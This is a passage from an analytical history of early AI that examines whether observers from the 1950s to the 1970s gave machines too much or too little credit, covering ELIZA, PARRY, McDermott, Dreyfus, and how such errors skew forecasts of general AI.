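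Lee used factor analysis, a method that groups statements by whether the same people tend to agree with them. Two groups emerged. One presented the computer as a "beneficial tool of man" that speeds up science and helps businesses to run. The other presented it as an "awesome thinking machine". Martin lists five statements from the second group:

- computers can think like a human being thinks
- they sort of make you feel that machines can be smarter than people
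- there is no limit to what these machines can do
- electronic brain machines are kind of strange and frightening
- they are so amazing that they stagger your imagination

Lee found that the two attitudes were independent, so people who held one were no more or less likely to hold the other. The same person could therefore think of a computer both as a handy tool for forecasting the weather and as something that thinks.

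The independence of the two views is a little less impressive than it sounds, because researchers often set up factor analysis so that it can only produce unrelated groups. But if people had seen the views as opposites, the statements would have formed a single group, with people who agreed with one view tending to disagree with the other. *A survey of attitudes toward computers*, which reports an Australian survey from about a decade later, misses this point when it describes Lee's respondents as regarding computers as "either" tools or thinking machines.

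It is harder to tell from the survey how much people over-credited machines. Only the first of Martin's five statements plainly attributes thought to a machine. Someone can find computers frightening, or feel that machines can be smarter than people, and still be sure that computers understand nothing. The fourth statement contained the word "brain", so people who agreed with it didn't choose the word themselves. All five statements were also worded in the same direction, so people who tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out would have appeared to believe in thinking machines.

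A Canadian survey suggests that these differences mattered. *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972), a report by the Social Survey Research Centre for the Canadian government, found that 53 per cent of respondents saw almost no limit to what computers could do. Only 14 per cent said that computers could think as humans do, and 16 per cent credited them with "intelligence". Most of those who saw almost no limit therefore did not attribute humanlike thought to computers. They may still have overestimated the machines' competence, but "almost no limit" could also be a forecast, which would have been hard to call wrong in 1972.

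Three years later the magazine Creative Computing surveyed 843 people in the United States and Germany, and the results appeared in *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (Ahl, 1976). A third of the respondents had some training or experience in computing, so they were hardly a cross-section of the public. Among the adults, 80 per cent agreed that computers were best suited to repetitive tasks, compared with 57 per cent of the young people, and this was a fairly accurate view of the computers of 1975.

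Martin writes that surveys in 1971, 1981 and 1991 again found a significant number of people who saw computers as awesome thinking machines, but she gives no percentages. She also does not compare people who read the stories with people who didn't, so the surveys cannot show that headlines caused this belief. She cites the media researcher Joseph Klapper, who held that the press contributes to people's attitudes but is not their main cause.

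The public also heard doubts about the brain metaphor. In the mid-1960s, Time's *The Cybernated Generation* reported that most scientists thought too much had been made of the likeness between computers and brains, and quoted a Honeywell engineer who put the computer at about the level of an amoeba. Manufacturers had a reason to play down what computers could do. Penn State describes a public relations campaign by the business-machine industry, including testimony before Congress, to counter the idea that electronic brains would destroy jobs. A manufacturer's claim that its product cannot think may be correct, but it is weak evidence of what the company's engineers believed.

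### A psychiatrist's proposal and Weizenbaum's objection

Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who had once collaborated with Weizenbaum, overrated a program that imitated a therapist, although psychiatrists might be expected to see through one more readily than lay people. In 1966 he published *A Computer Method of Psychotherapy* with James Watt and John Gilbert. They said that their program needed more work before clinical use. If it proved beneficial, they wrote, hospitals short of therapists could use it, and one computer shared among many terminals could handle several hundred patients an hour. Human therapists would help design and run the system.

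Colby and his colleagues justified the idea by describing the human therapist as an information processor working from rough rules about what to say in which circumstances. If that is most of what a therapist does, a program that follows similar rules is already doing part of the job. Their generous opinion of the program rested on a modest view of their own profession, and their argument didn't require the program to understand anybody. They lacked evidence that it worked. Their paper was a preliminary communication without a controlled trial, and much of its case depended on an untested condition.

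The astronomer Carl Sagan was also enthusiastic. In 1975 he imagined a network of computer terminals, something like telephone booths, where people could talk to a nondirective therapist for a few dollars a session. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* quotes the passage in its account of Weizenbaum's quarrel with his field. Weizenbaum told McCorduck that the real break came over the claim that ELIZA had therapeutic significance. In 1984 he said that with ten more minutes' thought he might have had the program imitate a bartender instead of a psychiatrist.

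Weizenbaum raised two objections. In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that one person can help another with emotional problems only by sharing some of the other's experience of them, which a program cannot do. He also wondered how psychiatrists must see their own work with patients if they can mistake a mechanical parody of one interviewing technique for the essence of a human encounter. A trial could provide evidence against his claim about what therapy requires.

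His other objection would hold whatever a trial showed. He wrote, in a passage that *The Limits of Computation* quotes, that computers can make psychiatric judgments and may even get some of them right, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He accepts that the machine can do the task but says that people ought not to use it, so this objection is not a case of an expert giving machines too little credit.

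John McCarthy, a founder of AI research at MIT and Stanford, called the book "moralistic and incoherent". He replied that using programs as therapists, as Colby had proposed, "would be moral if it would cure people", but that computer science was not up to it, and perhaps psychiatrists weren't either. So McCarthy, the leading defender of AI in this dispute, thought less of existing programs as therapists than Colby, a psychiatrist, did.

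Later evidence supports Colby's hope more than his program. In 1990 Paulette Selmi and colleagues reported a small randomized trial in which depressed patients who worked through cognitive behavioural therapy on a computer improved about as much as those who saw a therapist, and both groups improved more than patients on a waiting list. The program taught structured lessons and exercises and did not depend on keeping up a conversation, so the trial provides little evidence about what ELIZA's descendants could have done in 1966. It is evidence, however, against the view that only someone who shares in a person's emotional problem can help with it.

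### Psychiatrists and PARRY

Colby's next program, PARRY, played the patient, a 28-year-old post office clerk who had got into trouble with bookmakers and believed that the Mafia was after him. Colby's group wrote it separately from ELIZA, as a model of a theory of paranoia, although Smithsonian magazine describes it as an adaptation of ELIZA. Unlike DOCTOR, PARRY kept running scores for fear, anger and mistrust. A question about horse racing or gangsters raised the fear score, and an insult raised the anger score. The program used the scores to choose between answering, dodging the question, accusing the interviewer and ending the interview. The same question could therefore get a friendly answer early in an interview and a hostile one later.

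In 1972 Colby, Franklin Hilf, Sylvia Weber and Helena Kraemer reported tests in which eight psychiatrists each used a teletype to interview PARRY and a real patient diagnosed with paranoia. Nobody told the psychiatrists that one of the two was a program, because the tests were mainly meant to have them rate how paranoid each interviewee seemed.

Colby's group then tested directly whether people could tell PARRY from a patient. They sent 100 psychiatrists transcripts of an interview with each and asked which was which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right and 20 were wrong. They sent the same transcripts to 100 computer scientists, and of the 67 who replied, 32 were right and 35 were wrong. Altogether, 53 of the 108 were right, or 49 per cent, about what they would have scored by guessing.

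This result, often cited as proof that PARRY fooled psychiatrists, cannot show whether they tended to give machines too much credit or too little. The test had only two transcripts, so everyone who took the program for a patient also took a patient for a program. Each wrong answer therefore contains one error of each kind. The replies suggest that the transcripts gave readers no useful clues, though with 41 replies the true success rate among psychiatrists could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 67 per cent.

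The computer scientists presumably knew far more about programs than the psychiatrists did, but this did not improve their results. Knowing how programs work in general is evidently different from knowing the rules of a particular program, and only the second kind of knowledge made Weizenbaum's observer less impressed.

PARRY's role as a paranoid patient also made its lack of understanding harder to notice, as DOCTOR's role as a psychotherapist had. Psychiatrists expect evasive or irrelevant answers from such a patient, so a convincing interview was poor evidence that PARRY understood the questions. Weizenbaum made this point in a 1974 letter to a computing journal, in which he jokingly announced a program that simulated an autistic child by responding exactly as the patient would, "that is, not at all".

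Colby did not consider the coin-toss result conclusive. He thought that asking judges only to identify the machine told a modeller too little about what to fix, so he then had judges rate transcripts one characteristic at a time. On these ratings PARRY differed from the patients, partly because it seemed to understand less of what people said to it. Experts of the same kind had missed this weakness, the program's main one, when asked only to identify the machine.

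### Programmers and their own labels

Drew McDermott, a young AI researcher who had trained at MIT, argued in 1976 that even the people who wrote the programs were not immune to the ELIZA effect. His article, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, criticized AI researchers for using "wishful mnemonics", names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL for parts of their programs. Such names have no effect on what a program does. A researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question", McDermott wrote, and may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself".

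His remedy was to rename the loop G0034 and see whether one could still convince anybody that it did some part of understanding. A miniature program shows how this works. Suppose a researcher writes the following routine and table:

UNDERSTAND: look up each word of the SENTENCE in KNOWLEDGE. If it is there, add its MEANING to BELIEFS.

KNOWLEDGE: mother = FAMILY, brother = FAMILY, boss = WORK

Given "My brother hates his boss", the program adds FAMILY and WORK to its BELIEFS. On a printout this looks quite promising. The program has apparently understood that the sentence concerns a family matter and a problem at work, and it now believes something about both. With neutral names, the same program reads:

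G0034: look up each item of LIST-1 in TABLE-1. If it is there, add the item beside it to LIST-2.

TABLE-1: mother = X1, brother = X1, boss = X2

Given the same sentence, G0034 adds X1 and X2 to LIST-2. The computer has taken the same steps as before, but nobody would suppose from X1 and X2 that the machine believed anything. These names also make it easier to notice that "My boss hates his brother" and "I have no brother and no boss" would produce the same result. The program does not record who hates whom, or whether either person exists.

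The renaming test removes only the credit that rested on a routine's name. It does not show that the program lacks an ability. A routine called ADD will still add after somebody renames it G0035, as anyone can check by giving it numbers. A programmer can name a routine UNDERSTAND just as easily whether it understands nothing or a great deal, so the name has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not change anyone's opinion of what the routine understands.

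McDermott's best example was a real program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in the late 1950s. It compared the present state of a puzzle with the goal and looked for a move that would reduce the difference. McDermott thought the name had caused a great deal of needless excitement, and suggested that Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher would have been more accurate. The original name described what the builders hoped the program would become rather than what it did.

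McDermott's programmers gave machines too much credit, although experts who know a program's rules are usually thought to give too little. DOCTOR's users had only its replies to go on, while these programmers could see the whole program and were still misled by labels they had written themselves. McDermott didn't count how many colleagues had made this mistake, and he admitted at the end that most AI workers were responsible people who knew the field's pitfalls. But he was criticizing his own side and named specific programs, so readers could check his examples. That makes his account better evidence than a general impression of the field's enthusiasm or a list of its bold predictions, such as Minsky's 1967 claim that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation, which American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* quotes.

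### Armer's defence of machines

Scientists were disagreeing in public well before McDermott wrote. At the start of CBS's *The Thinking Machine*, a television programme from about 1960, one scientist says he won't agree that machines think until he sees one produce something genuinely new. The next scientist begins a confident forecast. The first scientist's position is reasonable because he says beforehand what would change his mind, but much depends on what he would have accepted as new. Samuel's checkers program, for example, had already arrived at weights that Samuel did not know.

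Paul Armer, who ran computing at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, addressed such disagreements in a 1960 paper, *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*. He thought that hostility to intelligent machines was slowing the field's progress, and that much of this hostility came from treating intelligence as something a thing either has or lacks. Armer proposed a continuum with many dimensions. A machine could be far ahead of people on one, such as speed at arithmetic, and far behind on another. Researchers could then ask how to improve the machine instead of arguing over whether it was intelligent.

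Armer's proposal works against giving machines either too much credit or too little. Someone who thinks of intelligence as having several dimensions will not assume that a machine can hold a conversation because it is good at arithmetic, or deny that it is good at arithmetic because it can't hold a conversation. The proposal is less useful for deciding whether a machine understands, since Armer gave no way to measure most of the dimensions or decide which of them matter.

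Armer's paper is limited evidence that people gave machines too little credit in 1960. He was defending the field against its critics, and he chose which of their arguments to answer. Many of the critics denied that machines could ever think, a forecast that nobody could disprove with the machines of 1960. The paper does show that, six years before ELIZA, an insider already felt surrounded by people who gave machines too little credit.

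A speaker at a military electronics conference in September 1964 made a similar complaint. In *Time Is*, he argued that a demonstration of machine intelligence requires people to agree "in advance" on what would count as one. He had tried to get his colleagues to agree and had given up hope. Without an agreed standard, enthusiasts could count almost any success as intelligence, and sceptics could count none.

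### What Dreyfus got right and wrong

In the same year, Armer hired a critic, the MIT philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, as a RAND consultant to review research on artificial intelligence. Armer disliked the paper Dreyfus wrote and held it back for months. RAND issued it in December 1965 as *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*.

Dreyfus noticed that game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had each seen a striking early success on simple cases, then bold predictions, then very slow progress. He thought the early successes misled researchers because they were not first steps towards intelligence. He wrote that if they counted as progress, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon.

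Dreyfus explained the slowdown by pointing to things people do that he thought rules could not capture. A chess master's attention goes straight to the interesting part of the board, and he starts to count out variations only then, without examining thousands of moves. A person listening to an ambiguous sentence usually hears only the meaning that fits the situation, without running through the others. Dreyfus concluded that programs could handle simple games and routine tasks, that complex formal games such as chess would be very hard for them, and that ordinary language was out of their reach. He thought further progress on language would need a different kind of machine, and the brain was the only known model for one. He held that a digital computer following explicit rules could not be intelligent, but he did not rule out intelligence in other kinds of machine.

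Most people remember what Dreyfus said about chess. Simon and Newell had predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, and Dreyfus reported that their program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. In 1967 Dreyfus played Mac Hack, a new program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and lost. The AI researchers' association joked in its newsletter that the machine could beat Dreyfus even though a ten-year-old could beat the machine.

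Dreyfus protested that he had never said a computer could not play chess, only that computers had played badly up to 1965. He was right about what he had said, and one game against an amateur is a weak test of his general argument. But he had used a program's loss to a child as evidence against chess programs, and anyone who treats chess results as evidence should give a program some credit when it wins. Mac Hack also played in human tournaments that year and beat some of its opponents.

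Seymour Papert, who helped to lead AI research at MIT, answered Dreyfus in January 1968 with a long, scornful memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*. Papert's favourite example came from a 1967 paper in which Dreyfus discussed the difficulties of building robots. As Papert summarized it, Dreyfus thought it unreasonable to expect a digital computer to move a robot's arm quickly enough for a game of ping-pong.

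Some of these questions were settled before the end of the symbolic era. By 1988 Russell Andersson at Bell Laboratories had built a robot that played ping-pong against people under modified rules. In November of that year the chess computer Deep Thought beat a grandmaster, Bent Larsen, in a tournament. It won by examining hundreds of thousands of positions a second, without anything like a master's sense of where to look. Dreyfus had described how people play chess and assumed that a machine would need to do something similar to play well. Millière and Rathkopf call this mistake mechanistic chauvinism, and it led Dreyfus to expect too little of chess computers.

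Dreyfus's judgment held up much better on language and on the field's general prospects. A year after his report, the ALPAC committee reached the same conclusion about machine translation. By 1988 no symbolic program could follow an ordinary conversation on whatever subject people raised, and the most successful programs still worked in narrow areas, using knowledge their builders had put in. The forecast of a chess champion within ten years was off by about thirty years. Papert could fairly accuse Dreyfus of careless arguments and ignorance of programming, but Dreyfus judged the programs more accurately on these questions.

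Dreyfus based his verdicts on chess and conversation on one argument, that people don't think by following explicit rules. That argument leads to good predictions when the human way of doing a task is the only workable one, but not when a fast machine can do the task another way. Nobody in 1965 could reliably tell these two kinds of task apart, and Dreyfus guessed wrong about chess while his opponents guessed wrong about conversation.

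The quarrel was meant to damage the field but may have helped it. *Imagining the Thinking Machine* argues that controversy helped spread the idea of a thinking machine, because sceptics added to the attention it received among scientists and the public. A reader who first met the subject through Dreyfus's chess game would at least have learned that a computer had beaten a philosopher at chess.

### Did one error follow the other?

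Krašovec instead sorts these judgments by date. In his view, the ELIZA effect prevailed while machines were weak, and the AI effect took over once they became strong. He argues that the more intelligent machines are, the less recognition people give them.

The 1960s do not fit this account well. Armer was complaining about hostile attitudes in 1960, interviewers in 1963 found both awe and a practical attitude in the same population, and Dreyfus's report came out within a few months of ELIZA. Some of the sceptics were right, so they do not all count as examples of the AI effect. But Krašovec does count the critics of the checkers program whom McCorduck described, and they were writing machines off in the same years when he says people mostly gave them too much credit.

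Krašovec also compares different groups of people, citing ELIZA's users for the 1960s and mostly academic critics for recent years. A fair comparison would match users with users and critics with critics across the two periods. Dreyfus was as dismissive as the critics of AlphaGo. Smithsonian magazine reports that some of today's users have fallen in love with their AI companions, a reaction at least as strong as any recorded among DOCTOR's users. Krašovec treats Blake Lemoine's belief that LaMDA was sentient as a rare exception that met with scorn, but the scorn came largely from commentators and is weak evidence of what ordinary users think.

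In a sense, Krašovec's pattern is bound to appear even if attitudes don't change. Suppose people rate every machine at 5 out of 10, whatever it can do. They will give too much credit to a machine that deserves 2 and too little to one that deserves 8. In general, there is more room to overrate a weak machine and to underrate a strong one. To show that attitudes had reversed, Krašovec would need the same question put to the same kind of people over several decades. The surveys Martin lists come closest, but they used different samples in different countries.

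The table lists the judgments from this period that we can assess, at least partly, from the record. "Strength" means how strong the evidence is for the direction given.

| Observer | Program or claim | Direction of error | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC's inventors and testers, 1946 | That the machine was a brain | None; they denied it correctly | Strong |
| US public, 1963 | Computers as "awesome thinking machines" | Too much credit from some people | Moderate; large sample, loosely worded statements |
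| Canadian public, 1972 | That computers think as humans do | Too much credit from about one in seven | Moderate; a direct question, but a single survey |
| Colby, Watt and Gilbert, 1966 | A program as therapist | Probably too much credit for competence, none claimed for understanding | Weak; they made the proposal conditional on later results |
| Weizenbaum, 1976 | The same | Possibly too little credit for competence; his main objection was moral | Weak |
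| Psychiatrists and computer scientists, 1972 | PARRY's transcripts | No consistent direction | Moderate; 108 replies to 200 letters |
| AI programmers, to 1976 | Routines and programs with names like UNDERSTAND | Too much credit | Moderate; an insider's examples, no count |
| Critics whom Armer answered, 1960 | Machine intelligence in general | Too little credit, in Armer's view | Weak; an opponent's account |
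| Dreyfus, 1965 to 1967 | Chess and ping-pong | Too little credit | Strong; machines did both by 1988 |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Translation and conversation | None for symbolic programs | Strong |

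## How the two errors distort estimates of when general AI will arrive

Dreyfus and his opponents also disagreed about the future, which nobody could check at the time. To forecast when general AI will arrive, a person has to estimate how able a machine must be to qualify, how able the best machines are now, and how fast they are improving. If all three were numbers on one scale, division would do the rest:

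time left = (level required − present level) / yearly progress

Suppose, with invented numbers, that general AI requires 100 points of ability, and that today's machines have 20 and gain 2 a year. General AI is then 40 years away. An observer who sees more intelligence in the machines than they have might put them at 60 and expect general AI in 20 years. Another observer stops counting each ability once a machine has it, so he puts the machines at only 5. He also discounts most of the field's past achievements, so he thinks the machines gain only half a point a year and expects general AI in 190 years.

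Even in a public with equal numbers of both observers, the errors would not cancel. The average of their forecasts, 20 and 190 years, is 105 years, far above the correct 40. Over-crediting the present level can shorten the forecast by at most 40 years, but underestimating progress can lengthen it by any number of years, because halving the estimate of progress doubles the forecast time.

The first observer may also overestimate progress. If the field started from zero ten years ago, a level of 60 implies a gain of 6 points a year, and he would expect general AI in less than seven years. The average forecast would then be about 98 years, which is hardly better.

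The AI effect can also raise the level required. If people respond to each year's 2 points of progress by demanding 2 points more, the gap stays at 80 points and the goal is always 40 years away. This can happen when the goal is "intelligence", a word whose meaning people can change, but not when the goal is a machine that does every job people did in 1960, because that list is fixed.

Intelligence does not really fit on one scale, as Armer argued in 1960. Suppose a machine needs 100 points in both chess and conversation. It has 90 in chess and gains 5 a year, but only 10 in conversation and gains 1 a year. Its average score is 50 and rises by 3 a year, which suggests it will reach the goal in about 17 years, but it will need 90 years to reach 100 in conversation.

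Progress may not be steady either. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) distinguish between problems that yield to hard work and money, which they call grind, and problems that need insight. People predict fairly well how long grind will take, but insight is harder to predict. Mathematicians, for example, seldom try to say when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from the nineteenth century. If general AI depends on insights that nobody has had yet, past progress is a poor guide to when they will come. The formula is still useful for asking which of its numbers a forecaster got wrong.

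### The forecasts of Simon, Newell and Minsky

Herbert Simon gave a lecture at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He had prepared it with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon said that the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that their abilities would increase rapidly until, in a "visible future", they could handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He thus gave an opinion on all three terms of the formula, though without numbers.

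The lecture also contained four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

Writers sometimes apply the ten years to the whole lecture. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), for example, gives a horizon of about ten years for the extreme changes the two men foresaw. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, points out that Simon applied the ten years only to the four specific predictions and put no date on the claim about the full range of human problems.

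Simon and Newell had some evidence. With J. C. Shaw, they had written the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work on the foundations of mathematics. Their evidence on chess was much thinner. On Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, a contemporary recalls laughing at the prediction because he had read about their chess program and knew too much about chess. His memory may be unreliable, since he dates the speech to 1956 and people can easily remember having laughed at a forecast that later failed, but his reason for laughing was good.

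The best chess programs of 1968 still played well below master level, and Deep Blue did not beat Kasparov until 1997, forty years after the lecture. The prediction about music is harder to score, since it doesn't specify which critics, or how many, had to approve. Old forecasts often have this defect, as Muehlhauser (2019) found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*

Simon went further in a 1960 essay, which many people date to 1965 because he reprinted it in a book that year. He wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like general AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep many jobs. Simon thought people would have their greatest comparative advantage in face-to-face services and in work in rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment.

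But under comparative advantage, people could keep jobs that machines were able to do, as long as the machines had even more valuable work elsewhere. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still operate and leave the typing to him. The context therefore softens Simon's forecast about employment but not his forecast about ability, which he based on a technical argument earlier in the essay. The forecast about ability failed badly, since no machine of 1980 could do more than a small part of the work people do.

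Minsky was more cautious in 1961, when he said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33, and he died in 2016 without seeing it happen. In 1967 he made a firmer prediction, that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm. He cited machines that played games, learned to play them, handled abstract mathematical problems and dealt with expressions in ordinary language.

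All of these machines existed. Samuel's checkers program and Slagle's SAINT covered the first three items on the list, and Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT solved school algebra problems posed in English. But in the 1990s, a generation after 1967, researchers were still far from having "substantially solved" the problem. Minsky had shown that programs could do something in several compartments of intellect, but not how much of each compartment they had covered, or that the others would take a similar amount of work.

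The boldest forecast attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In a November 1970 Life magazine article about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. According to the histories that Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky vehemently denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. His denial is more believable because he made it before the forecast had failed.

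Darrach's other errors also make his account less reliable. He misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described Shakey hurrying from office to office. Bert Raphael, who worked on the project, said that the team was changing computers during Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything to him. Darrach also wrote that Shakey could explore the Moon for months and lay planks over crevices "he had made up his mind to cross", but it could barely get along a straight corridor. Darrach showed the ELIZA effect by crediting the robot with abilities it lacked, and his article is better evidence of what Life's readers learned about AI than of what Minsky expected.

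### Which estimate was wrong

The genuine forecasts were all too early, as one would expect if the forecasters had given the machines too much credit. But a forecaster who sets the goal too low will also predict too early a date. In the illustration, someone who correctly puts the machines at 20 points but thinks general AI requires only 60 will also expect it in 20 years. To tell which mistake a forecaster made, one needs to know how capable he thought the machines of his time were.

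In 1962 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an "explosive development in science", driven by intelligent machines, would come in 1978. He had a low opinion of existing machines, since he thought the main problem was to build one with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He believed the rest would be fairly easy, and thought builders could get from the lizard to a human baby at many times the expense, and from there to a baby Newton for a small percentage more. Good did not over-credit the machines of 1962, but his date was still far too early because he underestimated how hard the remaining steps would be. By 1970 he had changed it to about 1994, give or take ten years, so the predicted wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

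A panel discussion in 1961 provides similar evidence. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who admitted he was no expert on computers, described what programs could not do. McCarthy replied that Pierce was right about present applications but that his general picture was "almost completely false" because it was static. The two men agreed about what programs could do at the time but disagreed about how fast they would improve. Minsky then offered to bet that the IBM 704, a computer of the day, would eventually read handwriting faster than a human. Pierce asked how long they would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

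In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, explained why people misjudge how hard tasks are. A chess amateur can appreciate the depth of a grandmaster's play, but nobody is an amateur at finding his way about or assembling things by hand. People have practised these tasks for most of their waking lives, so they do them without effort and assume they are simple. Michie compared flying to the Moon with walking to the tobacconist. Apollo's computer could rely on a few equations and on routines written for every probable situation. Someone walking to the tobacconist may find the stairs blocked or the front door locked, and no programmer could list everything that might happen on the way.

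In a 1983 book that Muehlhauser quotes, Edward Feigenbaum and McCorduck recalled that young AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s also thought that understanding great chess would reveal "the core of human intellectual behavior". They were wrong about what chess requires, and their mistake also encouraged giving machines too much credit, because it made every improvement in computer chess look like an improvement in general intelligence.

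Over-crediting played a more direct part in machine translation. In a 1954 demonstration, a program translated a few dozen Russian sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Asia Times attributes the exaggerated hopes this raised to the favourable choice of sentences, and compares them with the hopes raised by ELIZA. The program did translate those sentences, but people were wrong to suppose that it could do as well on sentences its makers had not chosen.

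Researchers also had incentives to promise too much. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, told Fortune in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, he and his colleagues were "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". His admission deserves some weight because he had little to gain by making it, though he did not say which forecasts he meant. Selection could also make published forecasts too optimistic, even if every forecaster was honest. AI Impacts suggests in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* that optimists are more likely to become experts in the field and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

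Incentives and selection may explain why the record contains so many bold forecasts, but not why the forecasters themselves found them plausible. The best explanation for that is that they underestimated how hard AI would be. This fits Good, who had such a low opinion of existing machines that he can't have been giving them too much credit, and McCarthy, who agreed with a sceptic about what machines could do. McCarthy accepted this explanation himself, recalling in 2006 that the Dartmouth summer project had disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

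Sceptics left few dated forecasts, so we cannot say how often the AI effect made people expect general AI too late. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early publications gave no opinion on the pace of progress, and that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it. In a talk, Armstrong contrasted the hopes of Dartmouth with Dreyfus's view, nine years later, that AI was close to its limit. He exaggerated the hopes, since the Dartmouth proposal was for a summer's work towards "a significant advance" on one or more problems, which is far short of general AI. Dreyfus was describing the limits of one kind of program, and he gave no dates for what other kinds might achieve.

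### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, credits the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming the mistake of treating an early success as measurable progress toward the goal. Bar-Hillel had seen this mistake in machine translation. By 1952, people following the steps of a simple mechanical dictionary by hand had turned Russian scientific texts into a kind of English. Bar-Hillel (1962) recalled that an expert in the subject could usually make good sense of the result with some effort. Only a few problems seemed to remain.

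In a 1960 survey that the University of Arizona summarizes in its course notes, Bar-Hillel objected that researchers had solved the simplest problems first and that the "few" remaining were harder. Suppose building a translation program requires solving 100 problems, and researchers solve 80 of them in two years. At that rate, the other 20 would take six months. But if each of those takes twenty times as long as the earlier ones did, they will take ten years.

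Michie gives an example of a sentence that is hard to translate, from the AI researcher Terry Winograd. City councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence". Here "they" means the councilmen, but if the sentence ends "because they advocated revolution", "they" means the women. A program translating the sentence into French has to identify who "they" are, since French has a masculine and a feminine word for "they". The choice depends on how councils and revolutionaries tend to behave, which dictionaries and grammar rules don't cover. The next sentence may require knowledge of an unrelated subject.

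Game programs met a different obstacle, which researchers call the combinatorial explosion. If a player has 30 possible moves at each turn, a program must consider 27,000 lines of play to look three moves ahead and 729 million to look six moves ahead. A method that works well on a small problem can therefore be useless on one that seems only twice as big.

Michie came close to the fallacy himself. Two years before his 1973 article, he had listed seven things a working model of intelligence should be able to do, such as make plans, recover when they fail and learn from the results. By 1973 he could find each in some experimental program, and he thought complete models "at the most primitive level" were not very far off. But achieving the seven abilities in separate programs may be only a small step towards getting them to work together. To his credit, he had set the requirements in advance,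 and he warned that researchers still poorly understood the most important one, drawing general conclusions from examples.

Bar-Hillel's argument implies that the first step may be shorter than it looks. Dreyfus went further in 2012, arguing that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress towards AI, or even that AI was possible. If it is impossible, he wrote, it makes no sense to speak of incremental progress. In terms of the formula, skill at chess would not be on the scale, so a chess program would have no score, whether 5 points or 60, to subtract.

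Some first steps did lead to the goal. Around 1950 Turing and Claude Shannon each proposed that a chess program should choose its moves by minimax, as Samuel's checkers program later did. The program that lost to a ten-year-old worked this way, and so did Deep Blue. Researchers could have made most of the progress from the first of these programs to the second by doing the same thing faster and better. Translation programs, by contrast, became widely useful only after researchers replaced hand-written rules with statistical methods. In a 1995 talk, Macklovitch (1996) still judged that Bar-Hillel had been "almost entirely" right.

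Dreyfus could accept the example of chess, because a chess champion is not general AI. His stronger claim of no progress at all is harder to defend. Ten years after he published it, LaMDA could discuss ELIZA with an engineer, whether or not it understood the conversation. But LaMDA used statistical methods, so it does not vindicate the symbolic researchers' forecasts.

In 1957 nobody could tell that early success in chess would lead to further progress and that early success in translation would not. A forecaster in that position should give a wide range of dates. The first-step fallacy is a reason to distrust an early date, but not to prefer a late one.

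### Michie's poll

The famous forecasts came from a handful of people. Michie published the results of a 1972 poll that asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence how many years would pass before a computing system showed "intelligence at adult human level". According to Muehlhauser, 27 per cent said 20 years or less, 32 per cent said between 20 and 50 years, and 42 per cent said more than 50.

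*Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) points out that the median answer in Michie's survey was fifty years, later than in almost all the surveys that followed. The respondents apparently had only five options, so someone who expected 35 years may well have chosen 50. Even so, most of them were far less optimistic than Simon or Minsky had been. When Grace wrote, almost three quarters of the answers could still have turned out to be right. The fifty-year predictions reached their date in 2022, so more than half of the respondents had predicted too early a date, though few were wrong by as much as the famous forecasters.

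Michie did not report how the poll's respondents were chosen or how sure they were, and AI Impacts notes in *Michie Survey* that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. He warned that forecasters had no objective basis for their predictions and that he could only record samples of opinion. The poll also came after the disappointments in translation, so it cannot show what researchers expected in 1957. Some may have shared Simon's hopes and then given them up. Still, the poll contradicts the common belief that AI researchers have been promising success in twenty years since Dartmouth.

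### Armstrong and Sotala's collection of predictions

That belief comes largely from work by Armstrong and Sotala, who analysed 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when machines would match human cognitive abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the median answer if the source was a group of experts. They then compared the 62 predictions they classed as expert with the 33 they classed as non-expert.

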